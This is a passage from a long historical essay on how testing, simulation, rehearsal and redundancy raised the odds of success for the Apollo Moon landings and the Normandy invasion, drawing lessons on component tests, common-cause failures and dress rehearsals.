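Scott Simpkinson, who wrote the collection's chapter on testing, reports early failure rates of over 25% for many components and over 50% for some. By December 1969 the programme had run more than 15,000 of the new tests. Five per cent of the components failed when shaken and 10.3% when heated and cooled, even though the suppliers had considered them ready to install. Most of the faults were electrical. Poor workmanship caused the majority of faults, at a rate of about 5% that hardly changed over time, but the tests also caught design errors that qualification testing had missed. According to Low, this is because a qualification test tries only one or two examples, and finding a weakness that shows up only occasionally takes many.

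From these rates Simpkinson's team calculated that testing removed about 65 faults per flight that could have endangered the crew or the mission. That figure is probably too high, because the tests had to be harsher than flight to work, and some of those faults would not have caused a failure in flight. Low mentions that the vibration reaching many components inside the spacecraft was ten to a hundred times weaker than the level in the acceptance test. He still thought that without the tests "we very likely would still be waiting" for a landing. Even if only one fault in ten would have mattered in flight, testing removed six or seven of those per mission.

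Low assumed that any change to the hardware, however simple, invalidated earlier test and flight experience. He chaired a board that met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 proposed changes and approved 1,341 of them. Most proposals had already gone through lower panels, which is why the board rejected so few. The board examined a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in the same technical detail as the new hatch.

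### Flying the whole rocket at once

Wernher von Braun's engineers, who designed the Saturn rockets, had planned to flight-test the Saturn V one stage at a time, as they had done with its smaller predecessor. They would fly a working first stage with dummy upper stages, then add a working second stage, then a working third. George Mueller, who became head of NASA's human spaceflight office in 1963, overruled them that autumn and ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would carry three working stages and a spacecraft.

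Mueller's plan to fly all the real stages together on the first test sounded reckless to von Braun at first, but he came to accept the reasoning. A rocket with dummy upper stages bends and vibrates differently from the real one, so a successful flight would have been weaker evidence about the real rocket than it seemed. A dummy second stage would also waste the chance to learn about the real one if the first stage worked. And NASA did not have enough time or rockets for a long series of tests. Mueller could go straight from component tests to something close to an end-to-end test because the component tests were thorough, with every stage fired on a ground stand before it flew. The Soviet Union never fired the complete first stage of its N1 Moon rocket on the ground, and all four N1 flights failed.

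The first Saturn V flew without a crew on 9 November 1967 as Apollo 4. Low calls the flight almost letter perfect. It sent the command module back into the atmosphere at close to the speed of a return from the Moon, and the heat shield proved stronger than it needed to be.

Apollo 5 took a lunar module into Earth orbit with nobody on board in January 1968. Low's summary is that its guidance and engines worked well, but it omits an early shutdown of the descent engine. Engineers worried about a leaking valve had decided shortly before the flight to let fuel into the engine later than usual, and nobody told the programmers. The engine, the valve and the program each behaved as their designers intended, but thrust built up later than the program allowed for, so the onboard computer registered an engine failure and shut the engine off within seconds. Controllers in Houston took over and completed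 the main tests from the ground.

The second Saturn V flight, Apollo 6, went badly. During launch on 4 April 1968, the rocket shook along its length like a pogo stick. Two of the second stage's five engines then shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit, which would have kept a lunar mission from reaching the Moon. Part of the structure that would house the lunar module also broke away.

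One second-stage engine stopped because a narrow fuel line had broken. Another, which was healthy, stopped because crossed wires had sent it the first engine's shutdown signal. The fuel line had passed its tests on the ground because the very cold fuel inside it liquefied the surrounding air, and the liquid air damped the line's vibration. At high altitude there was no air to liquefy. Engineers found the weakness only when they repeated the test in a vacuum.

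Apollo 4 had flown the same design and shown none of these faults, so a single success, even of the whole rocket, had been weak evidence that the design was sound. Low says that the repeat flight proved very important in retrospect. The engineers redesigned the fuel line and added a way of damping the shaking, and NASA then put a crew on the next Saturn V. This was the boldest part of Mueller's policy of all-up testing, because the complete rocket had flown only twice before, and one of those flights had failed.

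### From Apollo 7 to the dress rehearsal

Low describes the rule for planning the crewed flights. Each step had to be large enough to gain something worth exposing astronauts to the usual dangers of spaceflight, but small enough that people could learn and practise the new procedures in the time available. The table shows the resulting sequence and the number of anomalies (anything that did not behave as expected) that NASA recorded in the spacecraft on each crewed flight.

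| Flight | Date | What was new | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in the command and service modules, 11 days in Earth orbit | 22 |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew on a Saturn V; flight to lunar orbit and back | 8 |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew in the lunar module; the two craft separate, meet and dock in Earth orbit | 26 |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | The same operations around the Moon, with a descent to about nine miles | 38 |
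| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Powered descent, landing, surface work, lift-off | 22 |

NASA had not originally planned to send Apollo 8 to the Moon, but in August 1968 it decided to send the command and service modules there without the lunar module. The lunar module was running late, the command and service modules were testing well, and trouble with the Lunar Orbiters' paths had shown that navigation near the Moon needed practice. NASA confirmed the decision after Apollo 7 succeeded.

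After Apollo 9, managers considered attempting a landing on the next flight but decided against it. They had not yet tested the lunar module in deep space, communicated with it at that distance or brought two spacecraft together in lunar orbit. Apollo 10 did all three. It also had a frightening moment when the lunar module tumbled for several seconds as its two halves separated, because the crew had left a guidance switch in the wrong position. A checklist could prevent the same mistake on the July landing mission.

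Flights that did more new things had more anomalies, and the dress rehearsal, Apollo 10, had the most. Low considers the combination of many anomalies and no failed missions the best proof that the design was right. The anomalies also show how much NASA was learning from the rehearsals. On Apollo 10, for example, the temperature of a fuel cell, one of the units that made the spacecraft's electricity, swung up and down during several orbits and set off an alarm. The swings did no harm, but nobody could guarantee that they would stay small on the next flight. Engineers at NASA and two contractors analysed the fuel cell and ran a complete one on the ground. They showed that a small disturbance could start the swings when the electrical load was high and the temperature low, and that the swings would always stay within limits. Low thought the same work might have taken a year as a research project.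 The engineers had about six weeks between flights, and less in practice because NASA loaded the spacecraft's propellants a month before launch.

By 20 July 1969, the new part of the mission began nine miles above the Moon. Few of its pieces were wholly new. The descent and ascent engines had each fired in space on three earlier flights, though the ascent engine had never launched a craft from the ground. Nobody had yet used these pieces in sequence close to the Moon's rocky surface.

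The crew were less confident than the earlier flights might suggest. Armstrong said decades later that he had put the chance of getting home safely at 90% and the chance of landing on that attempt at 50%. Michael Collins, who stayed in the command module, wrote in his memoir that he would not have given better than even odds on a successful landing and return. NASA's design goals were a 90% chance of completing the mission and a 99.9% chance of bringing the crew back, so Armstrong thought the crew were about a hundred times more likely to die than the design goals allowed.

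Armstrong estimated a 90% chance of returning safely but only a 50% chance of landing, so he thought the crew would survive most failures, typically by giving up on the landing and climbing back to orbit. NASA could then have tried again with the next spacecraft. The landing was therefore one-shot only in the cases where the crew could no longer give up on it.

### The simulators and the alarm

Apollo's astronauts trained for about 84,000 hours over the whole programme, and by Compton's figures they spent nearly 38,000 of those hours in simulators or in briefings for them. The simulators' share of training time rose from 36% for the crews of Apollo 7 to 10 to 56% for the crews of Apollo 11 to 14. Test pilots can learn a new aircraft by flying it a little faster and higher each day, but Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973) point out in *Apollo Experience Report* that astronauts had to be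 good at everything before lift-off, because lift-off committed them to the whole trip.

The two main simulators copied the cabins of the command module and lunar module down to the feel of the switches. A general-purpose computer imitated the spacecraft's own computer by running the same program, while a camera moving over a model landscape supplied the view from the window. At the busiest point before Apollo 11, about 375 contractors kept five simulators running and made over 30 changes a month to match changes in the real spacecraft and mission. Training determined how soon missions could launch. When the White House invited the Apollo 10 and 11 crews to dinner, Deke Slayton, who managed the astronauts, warned headquarters that losing one day of training would probably delay the launch by a month.

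A simulator cabin fixed to the floor could not prepare pilots for the last few hundred feet of the landing, because in the Moon's weak gravity a craft has to tilt much further than a helicopter to start or stop moving sideways. To let pilots feel this, NASA built a free-flying trainer with a jet engine that held up five-sixths of its weight. The trainer was dangerous, and in May 1968 Armstrong ejected from an early version moments before it crashed. Some planners had suggested leaving the landing to the computer and aborting if it picked a spot full of boulders. NASA accepted the danger of the trainer so that a pilot could fly past the boulders instead. In the cabin simulator, two astronauts who later flew the first two landings also made more than 220 practice landings just to settle how sensitive the hand control should be.

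Some simulations misled people. Gemini astronauts practised spacewalks in aircraft that dive to produce weightlessness for less than a minute at a time, which was too short to show how exhausting it was to work in a pressurised suit. NASA moved that training under water.

Controllers rehearsed too, sometimes against computer models and sometimes with a crew in the simulators. Before Apollo 11 they spent 18 days on rehearsals with a crew. Trainers introduced failures without warning, and on 5 July, eleven days before launch, Richard Koos's training team chose a computer alarm with the code 1201. Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes how Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, did not know what the code meant and called off the simulated landing. Koos told him and the flight director, Gene Kranz, that this had been a mistake, and gave the team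 four more hours of training on alarms the next day. Jack Garman, a 25-year-old computer specialist who supported Bales, listed the alarms and what to do about each.

Five minutes into the real descent, alarm 1202 came up. Armstrong and Aldrin had never seen it in training, and Armstrong asked what it meant. Garman knew from his list that it meant the computer was overloaded but could keep working if the alarm didn't come back too often. He told Bales to continue, Bales told Kranz, and the answer reached the crew in about half a minute. Four more alarms followed before the landing.

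The cause was a fault that the simulators had missed, because they did not copy the connection between one of the radars and the computer closely enough. The crew's checklist told them to leave the radar for tracking the command module switched on in a particular mode, partly so that it would be ready if they had to abort. In that mode, two electronic units that reported the radar's angles to the computer could count at full speed while measuring nothing. Each count took one of the computer's memory cycles, so the loss came to

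$$2 \times 6{,}400 \text{ counts per second} \times 11.72 \text{ microseconds} \approx 0.15$$

or 15% of its time. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA written two weeks after the landing, explains that the programmers had deliberately left a margin for some unknown drain on the computer, and had set it at about 10%. DuPont's margin at Hanford had been big enough for the xenon, but this one was too small.

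The computer's ability to restart was a second protection, and it saved the landing. When the computer ran out of room for new jobs, it restarted, dropped the backlog and resumed only the essential work, such as steering. Adler, who wrote part of the lunar module's software at MIT, says in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that his colleagues had tested the restarts extensively. Because of those tests, the controllers could trust the computer before anyone knew what was wrong with it.

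Some people at MIT knew about the radar's electronics, and many knew what a 15% loss would do to the landing program, but, according to the letter, "These folks never got together on the subject." This was the same kind of failure as on Apollo 5, and another example of component tests missing faults in the connections between components.

Monash Lens' *Koos control* claims that Apollo 11 would almost certainly have aborted without the simulated alarm. There is good evidence for this, since Bales did call an abort when he first met such an alarm in simulation. But "almost certainly" is too strong, because MIT engineers were also supporting the controllers that day and understood what a restart did. The exercise gave the controllers a practised answer, so they didn't have to argue about the alarm during the descent. It helped even though nobody had foreseen the radar fault, because the trainers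 had rehearsed the symptom, which was the same whatever caused it.

Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms had kept him looking inside the cockpit when he would normally have been studying the landing site. When he looked out, he saw that the computer was taking them towards a crater surrounded by large rocks. He took over the steering, flew past it and landed with little fuel left.

Preparation similarly helped Apollo 12, which lightning struck 36 seconds after launch. The strike knocked all three fuel cells offline and scrambled the readings in Houston. John Aaron, the controller for electrical systems, had seen the same pattern in an earlier ground test. He asked the crew to move an obscure switch to its backup position, which restored the readings. The fuel cells were back online within three minutes of launch.

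### Backups, and the engine that had none

According to Kenneth Kleinknecht, another of the managers who wrote for the 1971 collection, the design rule was that, as far as possible, no single failure should kill an astronaut or stop the mission, and a second failure in the same area should not prevent a safe abort. Low describes the method as building things simply and then doubling them. One fuel cell out of three was enough to get home. Engineers put some valves in a row, so that the flow would still stop if one stuck open, and others side by side, so that it would still start if one stuck shut.

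The lunar module had two guidance systems with different hardware and software, so a programming mistake in one would probably not be in the other. Kleinknecht admits that this was not the main reason for making them different, but it gave the crew some protection against a common-cause failure that two identical computers would not have provided.

The engines could also back each other up. If the service module's engine failed while putting the crew into lunar orbit, they could move to the lunar module and use its descent engine to head home. If that failed too, they could drop it and use the ascent engine.

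Under the mission rules, the response to a failure depended on when it happened. If an important system failed during roughly the first five minutes of the powered descent, the crew were to climb back to orbit. After that it was usually safer to land and take off again from the surface, so controllers would call an abort only if the failure was about to leave the crew unable to land, get back to orbit or breathe. If the radar for finding the command module failed before the two craft separated, they were to stay together, but the mission could go on if it failed afterwards, because the crew would have to find their way back without it whether they landed or not.

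None of these alternatives was available on the surface. The ascent engine had no substitute, and if it did not light, Armstrong and Aldrin would be stranded. The engineers therefore removed as many ways of failing as they could. The two propellants burned on contact, so the engine needed no ignition system. Gas pressure pushed them in, so it needed no pumps, and it had redundant sets of valves. The lining of the combustion chamber carried off heat by slowly charring away, which made cooling pipes unnecessary. Test firings on the ground totaled 153 minutes, about as long as twenty ascents from the Moon. When the first contractor's version burned unsteadily in development, NASA paid a second company to design a different injector, the part that sprays propellant into the chamber, and flew that one.

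*Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2020) lists three things that had to happen together for the crew to leave the Moon: explosive bolts had to release the descent stage, a guillotine had to cut the wires and other connections to it, and the ascent engine had to fire. Grumman, which built the lunar module, could test each of these on Earth but not all three together in lunar conditions. Joseph Gavin, who ran the project at Grumman, used to answer congratulations on a landing by saying that he wouldn't be satisfied until the crew had left the Moon and got home.

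Even so, the mission nearly failed in a new way after the moonwalk. Back in the cabin, Aldrin noticed that the knob of the circuit breaker that armed the ascent engine had snapped off, presumably because one of them had knocked it with his backpack. He pushed the breaker in with a felt-tip pen. The ascent stage lifted off on schedule, as it did on all six landings.

### Apollo 13

In April 1970, after two successful landings, an oxygen tank in Apollo 13's service module exploded on the way to the Moon. The spacecraft had three fuel cells so that it could lose two, but all three drew their oxygen from the same two tanks, which sat close together. The explosion destroyed one tank and damaged the plumbing of the other. Within a few hours, this common-cause failure had stopped all three fuel cells, and the command module had lost its main source of electricity and oxygen.

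The crew lived because the lunar module had oxygen, batteries and engines that did not depend on the service module. They used the cabin as a lifeboat and the descent engine, the planned backup for this purpose, to get onto a path home. Much of the rest was improvised, including a way of fitting the command module's square air-cleaning canisters to a system made for round ones. Astronauts on the ground tried out new procedures in the simulators before controllers read them up to the crew.

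The Apollo 13 crew were also lucky that the explosion happened on the way to the Moon. On the way home from a landing, they would already have used up much of the lunar module's supplies and then discarded it. Apollo 8 had gone into lunar orbit to test navigation sixteen months earlier, in December 1968, without a lunar module as a backup. The same explosion on that flight would almost certainly have killed its crew.

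The tank failed because it had been damaged on the ground. After a practice countdown in March, it would not empty normally, so technicians ran its heaters for hours to boil the oxygen off. The heaters' safety switches could not handle the launch pad's voltage and welded shut, and the heat ruined the insulation on wires inside the tank. When the crew later switched on a fan, a spark set the insulation alight. Simpkinson had found no sign of a failure caused by too much testing in the first six crewed flights. Preparations for the seventh damaged the spacecraft, and the usual checks did not reveal the damage.

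For Apollo 14, NASA added a third oxygen tank on the opposite side of the service module from the first two.

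## How did the Normandy landings succeed on the day?

The Allied planners could not rehearse the invasion on Normandy's enemy-held beaches the way NASA later rehearsed the Moon landing with Apollo 10, which took a crew to within nine miles of the Moon and back. They had other landings to learn from, and the only large one on the Channel coast had been a disaster.

### Landings before Normandy

On 19 August 1942 about 5,000 Canadians, with British commandos and a few Americans, raided the port of Dieppe, intending to leave the same day. In nine hours 3,367 Canadians were killed, wounded or captured. *Dieppe*, a chapter of the Canadian Army's official history, gives 907 dead and 1,946 prisoners, more prisoners than the army lost in the eleven months of fighting after D-Day. According to Henry's *The Planning, Intelligence, Execution and Aftermath of the Dieppe Raid* (1996), no other Western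 Allied operation of the war had as high a casualty rate.

The army mainly concluded from Dieppe that an assault needs overwhelming fire support in its first stages, according to another chapter of the Canadian history, *The Development of the Plan for Invading North-West Europe, 1940-1944*. Planners had proposed heavy bombers for the raid and then rejected them, so Dieppe mostly turned an existing suggestion into a requirement. The army also wanted vessels that could fire from close inshore. None existed, so the Allies converted tank landing craft to carry naval guns or at least 800 rockets. The navy concluded that ships and troops should train together permanently, so it kept the Dieppe ships together as Force J, which spent much of the next two years experimenting in the Channel and then carried a Canadian division to Normandy.

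The landings in French North Africa in November 1942 convinced planners that they needed headquarters ships with extra radio equipment. Planners had also assumed that an invasion must capture a large port at once, and the Germans had therefore concentrated their defences around the ports. The planners changed their minds after Sicily, in July 1943, where new landing ships and amphibious trucks supplied a large force over open beaches. In September 1943, the army landed at Salerno, on the Italian mainland, without a preliminary bombardment, apparently to keep surprise, and met fierce resistance. The American admiral in command reported that heavy bombardment was essential before any landing on defended beaches.

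Each of these precedents differed from Normandy in an important way. The Mediterranean has almost no tide, so supplying an army over a Sicilian beach was only weak evidence that it would work in the Channel. The converted gun craft first fought in Sicily, but they had little to do there because resistance was light.

### Divisions, tides and weather

In July 1943 General Frederick Morgan, who led the planning before Eisenhower's appointment, named three conditions for "a reasonable prospect of success". Germany's fighter force had to shrink, and the Allies had to create sheltered water off the beaches. The Germans also had to have no more than twelve full-strength, first-quality divisions in reserve in France and the Low Countries, and be able to move no more than three of them against the landing on the first day, five by the second and nine by the eighth.

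The third condition came from treating the invasion as a race to bring in troops. Planners later calculated that the Allies could have five seaborne and three airborne divisions ashore on the first evening, and more than twenty after three weeks. The air forces and the deception planners could learn from this kind of modelling what they had to achieve, although it could not show who would win the race. The air forces met the condition on fighters because the Luftwaffe in the west lost 5,009 fighters in the first five months of 1944 and could not replace their pilots. Bombing factories did not achieve this, as German deliveries of new fighters rose during the year.

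The Allies chose the date by the tides. The sea on the French Channel coast rises by more than six metres, and they would have preferred to land near high water, when the troops would have less open beach to cross. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the coastal defences, expected this. From February 1944 he covered the beaches with obstacles that the sea would hide by mid-tide, and Allied reconnaissance aircraft soon photographed them. The planners then switched to landing shortly after low water, so that engineers could blow gaps in the obstacles while they were dry.

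Parker (2011), in *The tide predictions for D-Day*, explains how the British calculated the times. A tide is the sum of many regular waves, each driven by some motion of the Moon, Sun or Earth:

$$h(t) = h_0 + \sum_i A_i \cos(\omega_i t + \varphi_i)$$

Here $h$ is the height of the water at time $t$ and $h_0$ is its average height. The frequencies $\omega_i$ come from astronomy and are the same everywhere. The amplitudes $A_i$ and the phases $\varphi_i$ depend on the shape of the coast, and people normally work them out from weeks of local measurements. Arthur Doodson's institute near Liverpool added the waves on two brass machines, with a gear for each wave. He kept the machines in separate rooms so that a single bomb would be unlikely to destroy both.

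Nobody had the right tidal amplitudes and phases for the landing beaches. The British had them for Cherbourg and Le Havre, on either side, but shallow water distorts the tide differently from place to place. Teams in small boats and midget submarines took a few measurements off the beaches at night. Using these, and probably the figures for Le Havre, a naval officer named William Farquharson estimated eleven pairs of amplitudes and phases and sent them to Doodson under a code name. "I am gambling on the inferred shallow-water constants," he wrote. Parker finds that Farquharson's numbers compare well with modern models, and Olson and Doescher (2012), in *Tides, moonlight, machines, and D-Day*, confirm that the water off Omaha rose by more than a metre an hour.

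The planners could not predict currents as well, because currents are harder to measure. At Utah, the westernmost beach, a current carried the first troops two kilometres from their target to a stretch that turned out to have weaker defences. At Omaha, the other American beach, a current pushed most of the early craft too far east even though the planners knew about it.

Swimmers also surveyed the British beaches in the winter of 1943–44, according to *The Plan of Attack* in the Canadian history. They brought back sand samples, because tanks might sink if soft clay lay underneath. The results led engineers to build tanks that could unroll a carpet over the soft patches.

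The airborne troops needed moonlight, the fleet needed darkness for the crossing, and the naval gunners needed about an hour of daylight before the landing. These requirements and the tide left 5, 6 and 7 June as possible dates. The next days that came close enough were 19 to 21 June, according to the chapter *D Day* in the US Army's history of Omaha. Eisenhower chose the 5th. On 3 June his forecasters forecast low cloud and strong wind, and before dawn on the 4th he postponed the invasion by a day, although some ships had already sailed and had to turn back. The forecasters then predicted a break in the weather lasting 24 to 36 hours. At 4.15 a.m. on the 5th he decided to go ahead.

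Modelling probably helped most clearly here, by keeping the fleet in harbour on a day when the landings might well have failed. But the forecast reached only a day or two ahead. If Eisenhower had waited for the next suitable tide, he would have faced the decision around 19 June, when one of the worst June storms in decades struck the Channel, and he could not have known it was coming.

The best-known prediction of losses was wrong. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the Allied air commander, told Eisenhower that the American airborne landings would be a slaughter. Eisenhower later recalled him predicting the loss of 70% of the glider troops and at least half of the parachutists. Eisenhower overruled him because he thought the landing at Utah Beach needed the airborne troops. The transport aircraft got through with light losses, but they scattered the parachutists badly.

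### Rehearsing everything except the enemy

Planners worried most about the few minutes after the bombardment ended and before the army could use its own guns ashore. British officers proposed that army artillery should fire from landing craft on the way in, along with rockets and small gun craft, and they tried this off Scotland in the spring of 1943. The army had not expected this plan to require a daylight assault, but Commodore John Hughes-Hallett, who had commanded the ships at Dieppe, pointed out that craft of such different sizes and speeds could not form up in the dark.

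Other exercises covered other stages. In July 1943 troops landed about 16,000 tons of stores on beaches in South Wales to practise supplying a corps for two weeks without a port. That autumn two corps moved through their camps to the southern ports as if to embark, and most of the troops turned round at the water's edge. Robert had similarly stopped the ball at the end of the ramp in the ball-and-cup exercise.

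The first full-scale trial of the assault took place at Studland Bay in Dorset in October 1943. Fog grounded the bombers, and bad weather ended the exercise early. The staff of the Canadian division that took part still concluded that the fire plan of navy, army and air force had proved "workable and feasible". This went further than the evidence, because the bombing had not happened. Later exercises confirmed much of the rest of the plan, but the fog had shown that weather could disrupt the bombing, as cloud later did at Omaha.

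In December 1943 the British government moved 3,000 people out of 30,000 acres of South Devon, according to its history blog (*D-Day is one of the best known invasions in history*, 2019). The beach there, Slapton Sands, resembled Utah Beach. By April the Americans had held ten exercises in the area, according to Combat Archives. The next, Exercise Tiger, was the dress rehearsal for Utah, with about 30,000 men, ships fully loaded with fuel and ammunition, and live shells fired over the troops' heads.

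Five minutes before the landing on 27 April was due to start, the admiral in charge ordered an hour's delay. Many units never got the order, so some troops landed under live fire. Nobody knows how many died. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Exercise Tiger Debacle, 28 April 1944* calls the estimates of up to 450 doubtful because they seem to include deaths at sea that night.

Eight tank landing ships were then on their way to the beach with the second wave. One of their two escorts had been in a collision and returned to port. The German navy knew from reconnaissance and radio intercepts that shipping was gathering, and had nine fast torpedo boats out looking for targets. British radar detected the boats, and the remaining escort received the warning. Its captain assumed that the landing ships had heard it too, but they had not, because their sailing orders had left out a change of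 radio frequency, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Exercise Tiger* explains. Torpedoes sank two of the ships and damaged a third. The memorial at Weymouth gives 749 dead (198 sailors and 551 soldiers), though another source counts 749 soldiers alone, which would raise the total to 947. By either figure, more men died in the rehearsal than in the real landing at Utah.

The faults were much like those that NASA later found in Apollo, in that each crew did roughly what its instructions said, but the instructions did not match. Some faults were easy to fix. Many soldiers had drowned because they wore their lifebelts wrongly, so the navy made sure that the men of the real invasion knew how to wear them. The torpedo boats were harder to deal with. They were still a threat when the fleet crossed the Channel, and most were destroyed in harbour only on 14 June, in a raid eight days after the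 landings.

Tiger also left out the night drop of airborne troops, the riskiest part of the Utah plan. The army had no aircraft to spare for them, so they went to their drop zones by truck, according to Historic England's *Witnessing Exercise Tiger*. The exercise therefore couldn't show how badly a night drop would scatter them.

The troops for the other four beaches held their dress rehearsals in the first week of May, in a group of exercises called Fabius. The Omaha troops used Slapton Sands. With a month to go, commanders could correct details but not change the plan. Some soldiers had rehearsed so often that the landing itself seemed familiar. One officer approaching Omaha on 6 June kept feeling that this was another exercise and that he would get a hot shower at the end.

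### Swimming tanks and floating harbours

Many engineers had died at Dieppe while working on foot to clear the way for tanks. The British then built the Assault Vehicle, Royal Engineers, a converted tank that let engineers work under armour. In April 1943 an infantry brigade attacked a full-scale copy of a German strongpoint to find out how to break into one, and reported favourably on a flame-throwing tank. Major-General Percy Hobart's 79th Armoured Division developed these machines and others, including one that beat the ground with chains to set off mines.

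The most daring equipment tested was an ordinary tank fitted with a canvas screen to keep it afloat and propellers to drive it through the water. It had never been in battle. An American naval officer, Lieutenant Dean Rockwell, ran trials and recommended on 30 April 1944 that the army use it. The historian Joseph Balkoski records that Rockwell also advised that, in rough seas, an army officer who knew the tank's limits should decide whether to launch. General Joseph Collins, who would command at Utah, watched an exercise and saw "too small a margin for safety". He asked for the tanks to be launched as close to shore as possible, but his superiors ignored him, according to American Heritage's *First Wave*.

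Morgan's demand for sheltered water led to two artificial harbours, called Mulberries, which tugs would tow across the Channel in pieces. Engineers tested three competing pier designs at Garlieston in Scotland and chose a floating roadway after it survived a storm that wrecked the other two. The storm was a much better test than calm weather would have been, but nobody had assembled a complete harbour before June 1944.

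### Omaha, and the storm

Morgan had planned to land three divisions because he had landing craft for no more. Eisenhower and General Bernard Montgomery, who would command the ground troops, thought the front too narrow. They widened it to five beaches and put airborne troops on both flanks. They accepted a month's delay to get the extra craft. They mainly wanted more strength and an earlier capture of the port of Cherbourg, but the extra beaches also meant that failure at one beach need not end the invasion.

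The Omaha landing came closest to failing. The army planned to land 96 tanks there with the first infantry, 64 of them amphibious. The 741st Tank Battalion's amphibious tanks were due to launch 6,000 yards out, in waves of three feet or more. The sea tore their canvas screens and flooded their engines, and two of the 29 that entered the water reached the beach. The battalion's other three amphibious tanks arrived on a landing craft. The US Army's history attributes this to the craft's damaged ramp, while D-Day Overlord's *Did all the American amphibious tanks really sink at Omaha Beach?* credits its officers, who refused to launch the rest after seeing their first tank sink.

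The officers carrying the other battalion, the 743rd, faced the same sea and took all 32 of its amphibious tanks to the beach. German guns then knocked out half the tanks in one company, but the battalion still had about 40 of its 48 tanks on the beach, including the ordinary ones, while the 741st had 16 in action. The two battalions could back each other up because different people decided for each. A single order for both could have put all 64 amphibious tanks in the water. At Utah, landing craft that were running late launched their tanks much closer to shore than planned, which was in effect what Collins had requested, and 28 of the 32 arrived.

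The other kinds of fire support at Omaha were less independent than they looked. Cloud forced the American heavy bombers to aim by instruments. To avoid hitting the approaching boats, they delayed releasing their bombs by up to 30 seconds, so more than 13,000 bombs fell between a few hundred yards and three miles behind the beach. The rough water that sank the tanks also spoiled the aim of the guns firing from landing craft, and seasickness weakened the infantry. Planners had provided bombers, tanks, rockets and artillery partly so that one could make up for another, but bad weather caused a common-cause failure, reducing the effect of nearly all of them at once.

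The engineers had orders to blow sixteen gaps through the obstacles in half an hour. They made six complete gaps and three partial ones, and could mark only one of them. Parker writes that more than half of the engineers died, but the US Army's history puts their total casualties that day, including the wounded, at 41%.

General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landings, briefly considered sending Omaha's later waves to other beaches. This proved unnecessary because small groups of infantry climbed the bluffs between the German strongpoints from about eight o'clock, and destroyers came in close to fire at the defences. *The NEPTUNE Assaults*, by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, credits the invasion's success mainly to the troops' determined courage. It quotes an admiral who thought the naval part had gone to plan "not necessarily because it was a good plan". Courage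 alone had not been enough at Dieppe, but the infantry at Omaha also had later waves behind them and warships offshore, and the Germans had four other landings to deal with.

The storm of 19 June wrecked the American harbour off Omaha beyond repair. The British one at Arromanches survived, helped by the shelter of a reef, and engineers repaired it with parts from the American harbour. Having two harbours was only a partial safeguard, since one storm could hit both. Landing supplies on the open beaches was a more useful backup. It stopped during the storm, but afterwards the Americans ran ships aground at high tide and unloaded them on dry sand, landing more each day than they had expected to get through their harbour. They had learned the method in Sicily, and the exercises had shown that it could work on a tidal coast.

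### An opponent who could adapt

The Normandy planners faced an enemy who could study them and adapt, whereas the problems facing the builders of the Hiroshima bomb and the Apollo spacecraft stayed the same while people studied them. Rommel's beach obstacles forced the planners to change the hour of the landing and put demolition teams in the first wave. In March the Germans moved a fresh infantry division, the 352nd, to the stretch of coast that included Omaha, and Allied intelligence recognised this too late to change the plan. Rehearsals in Devon could not have revealed how the defenders would respond on the day.

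The Allies could still try to limit that response by misleading the Germans about where they would land. They had rejected the Pas de Calais, at the narrowest part of the Channel, because it was the obvious place to land and the Germans had fortified it accordingly. Their deception, Operation Fortitude, encouraged the Germans to keep expecting a landing there. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Neptune* calls it possibly the most extensive deception of its kind in the history of warfare. From April, radio operators exchanged invented messages for an army group supposedly preparing to attack the Pas de Calais. Allied bombers destroyed the bridges over the Seine, which German reserves would have needed wherever the Allies landed, but mostly spared those over the Loire until after D-Day, since attacking them would have suggested a landing in Normandy. On the night of the invasion,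 ships and aircraft imitated a fleet approaching a different part of the coast.

How much each deception contributed is uncertain. An earlier attempt had largely failed in September 1943, when the Allies sent a convoy towards the Pas de Calais to lure the German air force into battle and the Germans did not respond. *The Plan of Attack* cannot establish from German records whether the radio messages of 1944 worked, and finds that the Germans relied mainly on their agents. British intelligence controlled those agents in Britain and read enough German radio traffic to see which stories Berlin believed. The Germans kept an army near the Pas de Calais for weeks after 6 June, but the bombing of roads and railways also slowed them down, so deception doesn't fully explain their delay.

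Mistaken German expectations also helped. The high command expected a landing at a port, and the navy expected one at high water (NDU Press, 2021). Rommel thought the tides and the weather ruled out an attack in early June and went home for his wife's birthday.

### What the first day achieved

By midnight on 6 June the Allies held all five beaches but had missed most of their objectives inland.

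| Aim for 6 June | Result |
|---|---|
| Put five seaborne and three airborne divisions ashore | Largely achieved, with some units scattered or short of equipment |
| Capture Caen | British and Canadian troops took the northern half on 9 July and the rest by 20 July |
| Capture Bayeux | Taken on 7 June |
| Canadians to hold ground about ten miles inland | Reached about two-thirds of the way in places |
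| Omaha troops to reach their first-day line two hours before dark | Held a strip at most about a mile and a half deep |

The Omaha plan reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum allowed less than a day to clear the beach and advance to the line. By nine on the morning of the landings, only fragments of the assault battalions had reached the top of the bluffs. *Advance Inland*, from the same US Army history as *D Day*, describes them as short of heavy weapons and without tanks or artillery.

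The failure to capture Caen on D-Day mattered most. The British had called its capture "vital to the Army plan", and they took six weeks and suffered many thousands of casualties before they held it. The Allies could withstand this because they were bringing up troops faster than the Germans. Cherbourg fell at the end of June, later than Morgan had hoped, and its defenders had wrecked the port so thoroughly that the Americans depended on the beaches for weeks longer.

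## How much does each kind of preparation raise the odds?

The Allies used all four kinds of preparation before D-Day, so no one kind fully accounts for its success. But each kind deals with a different type of fault, which limits how much it can raise the odds.

| Support | What it deals with | A case where it worked | A fault that got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Consequences of laws and measurements people already have | Simulations turned Los Alamos away from an implosion design that might squeeze unevenly | The xenon that stopped Hanford's first reactor |
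| Test articles and component tests | False assumptions about a part | A sample of reactor plutonium ended the Thin Man gun | The mismatch between valve and program on Apollo 5 |
| Rehearsal | Faults in coordination | Exercise Tiger exposed orders that left out a change of radio frequency | The scattering of the real parachute drop |
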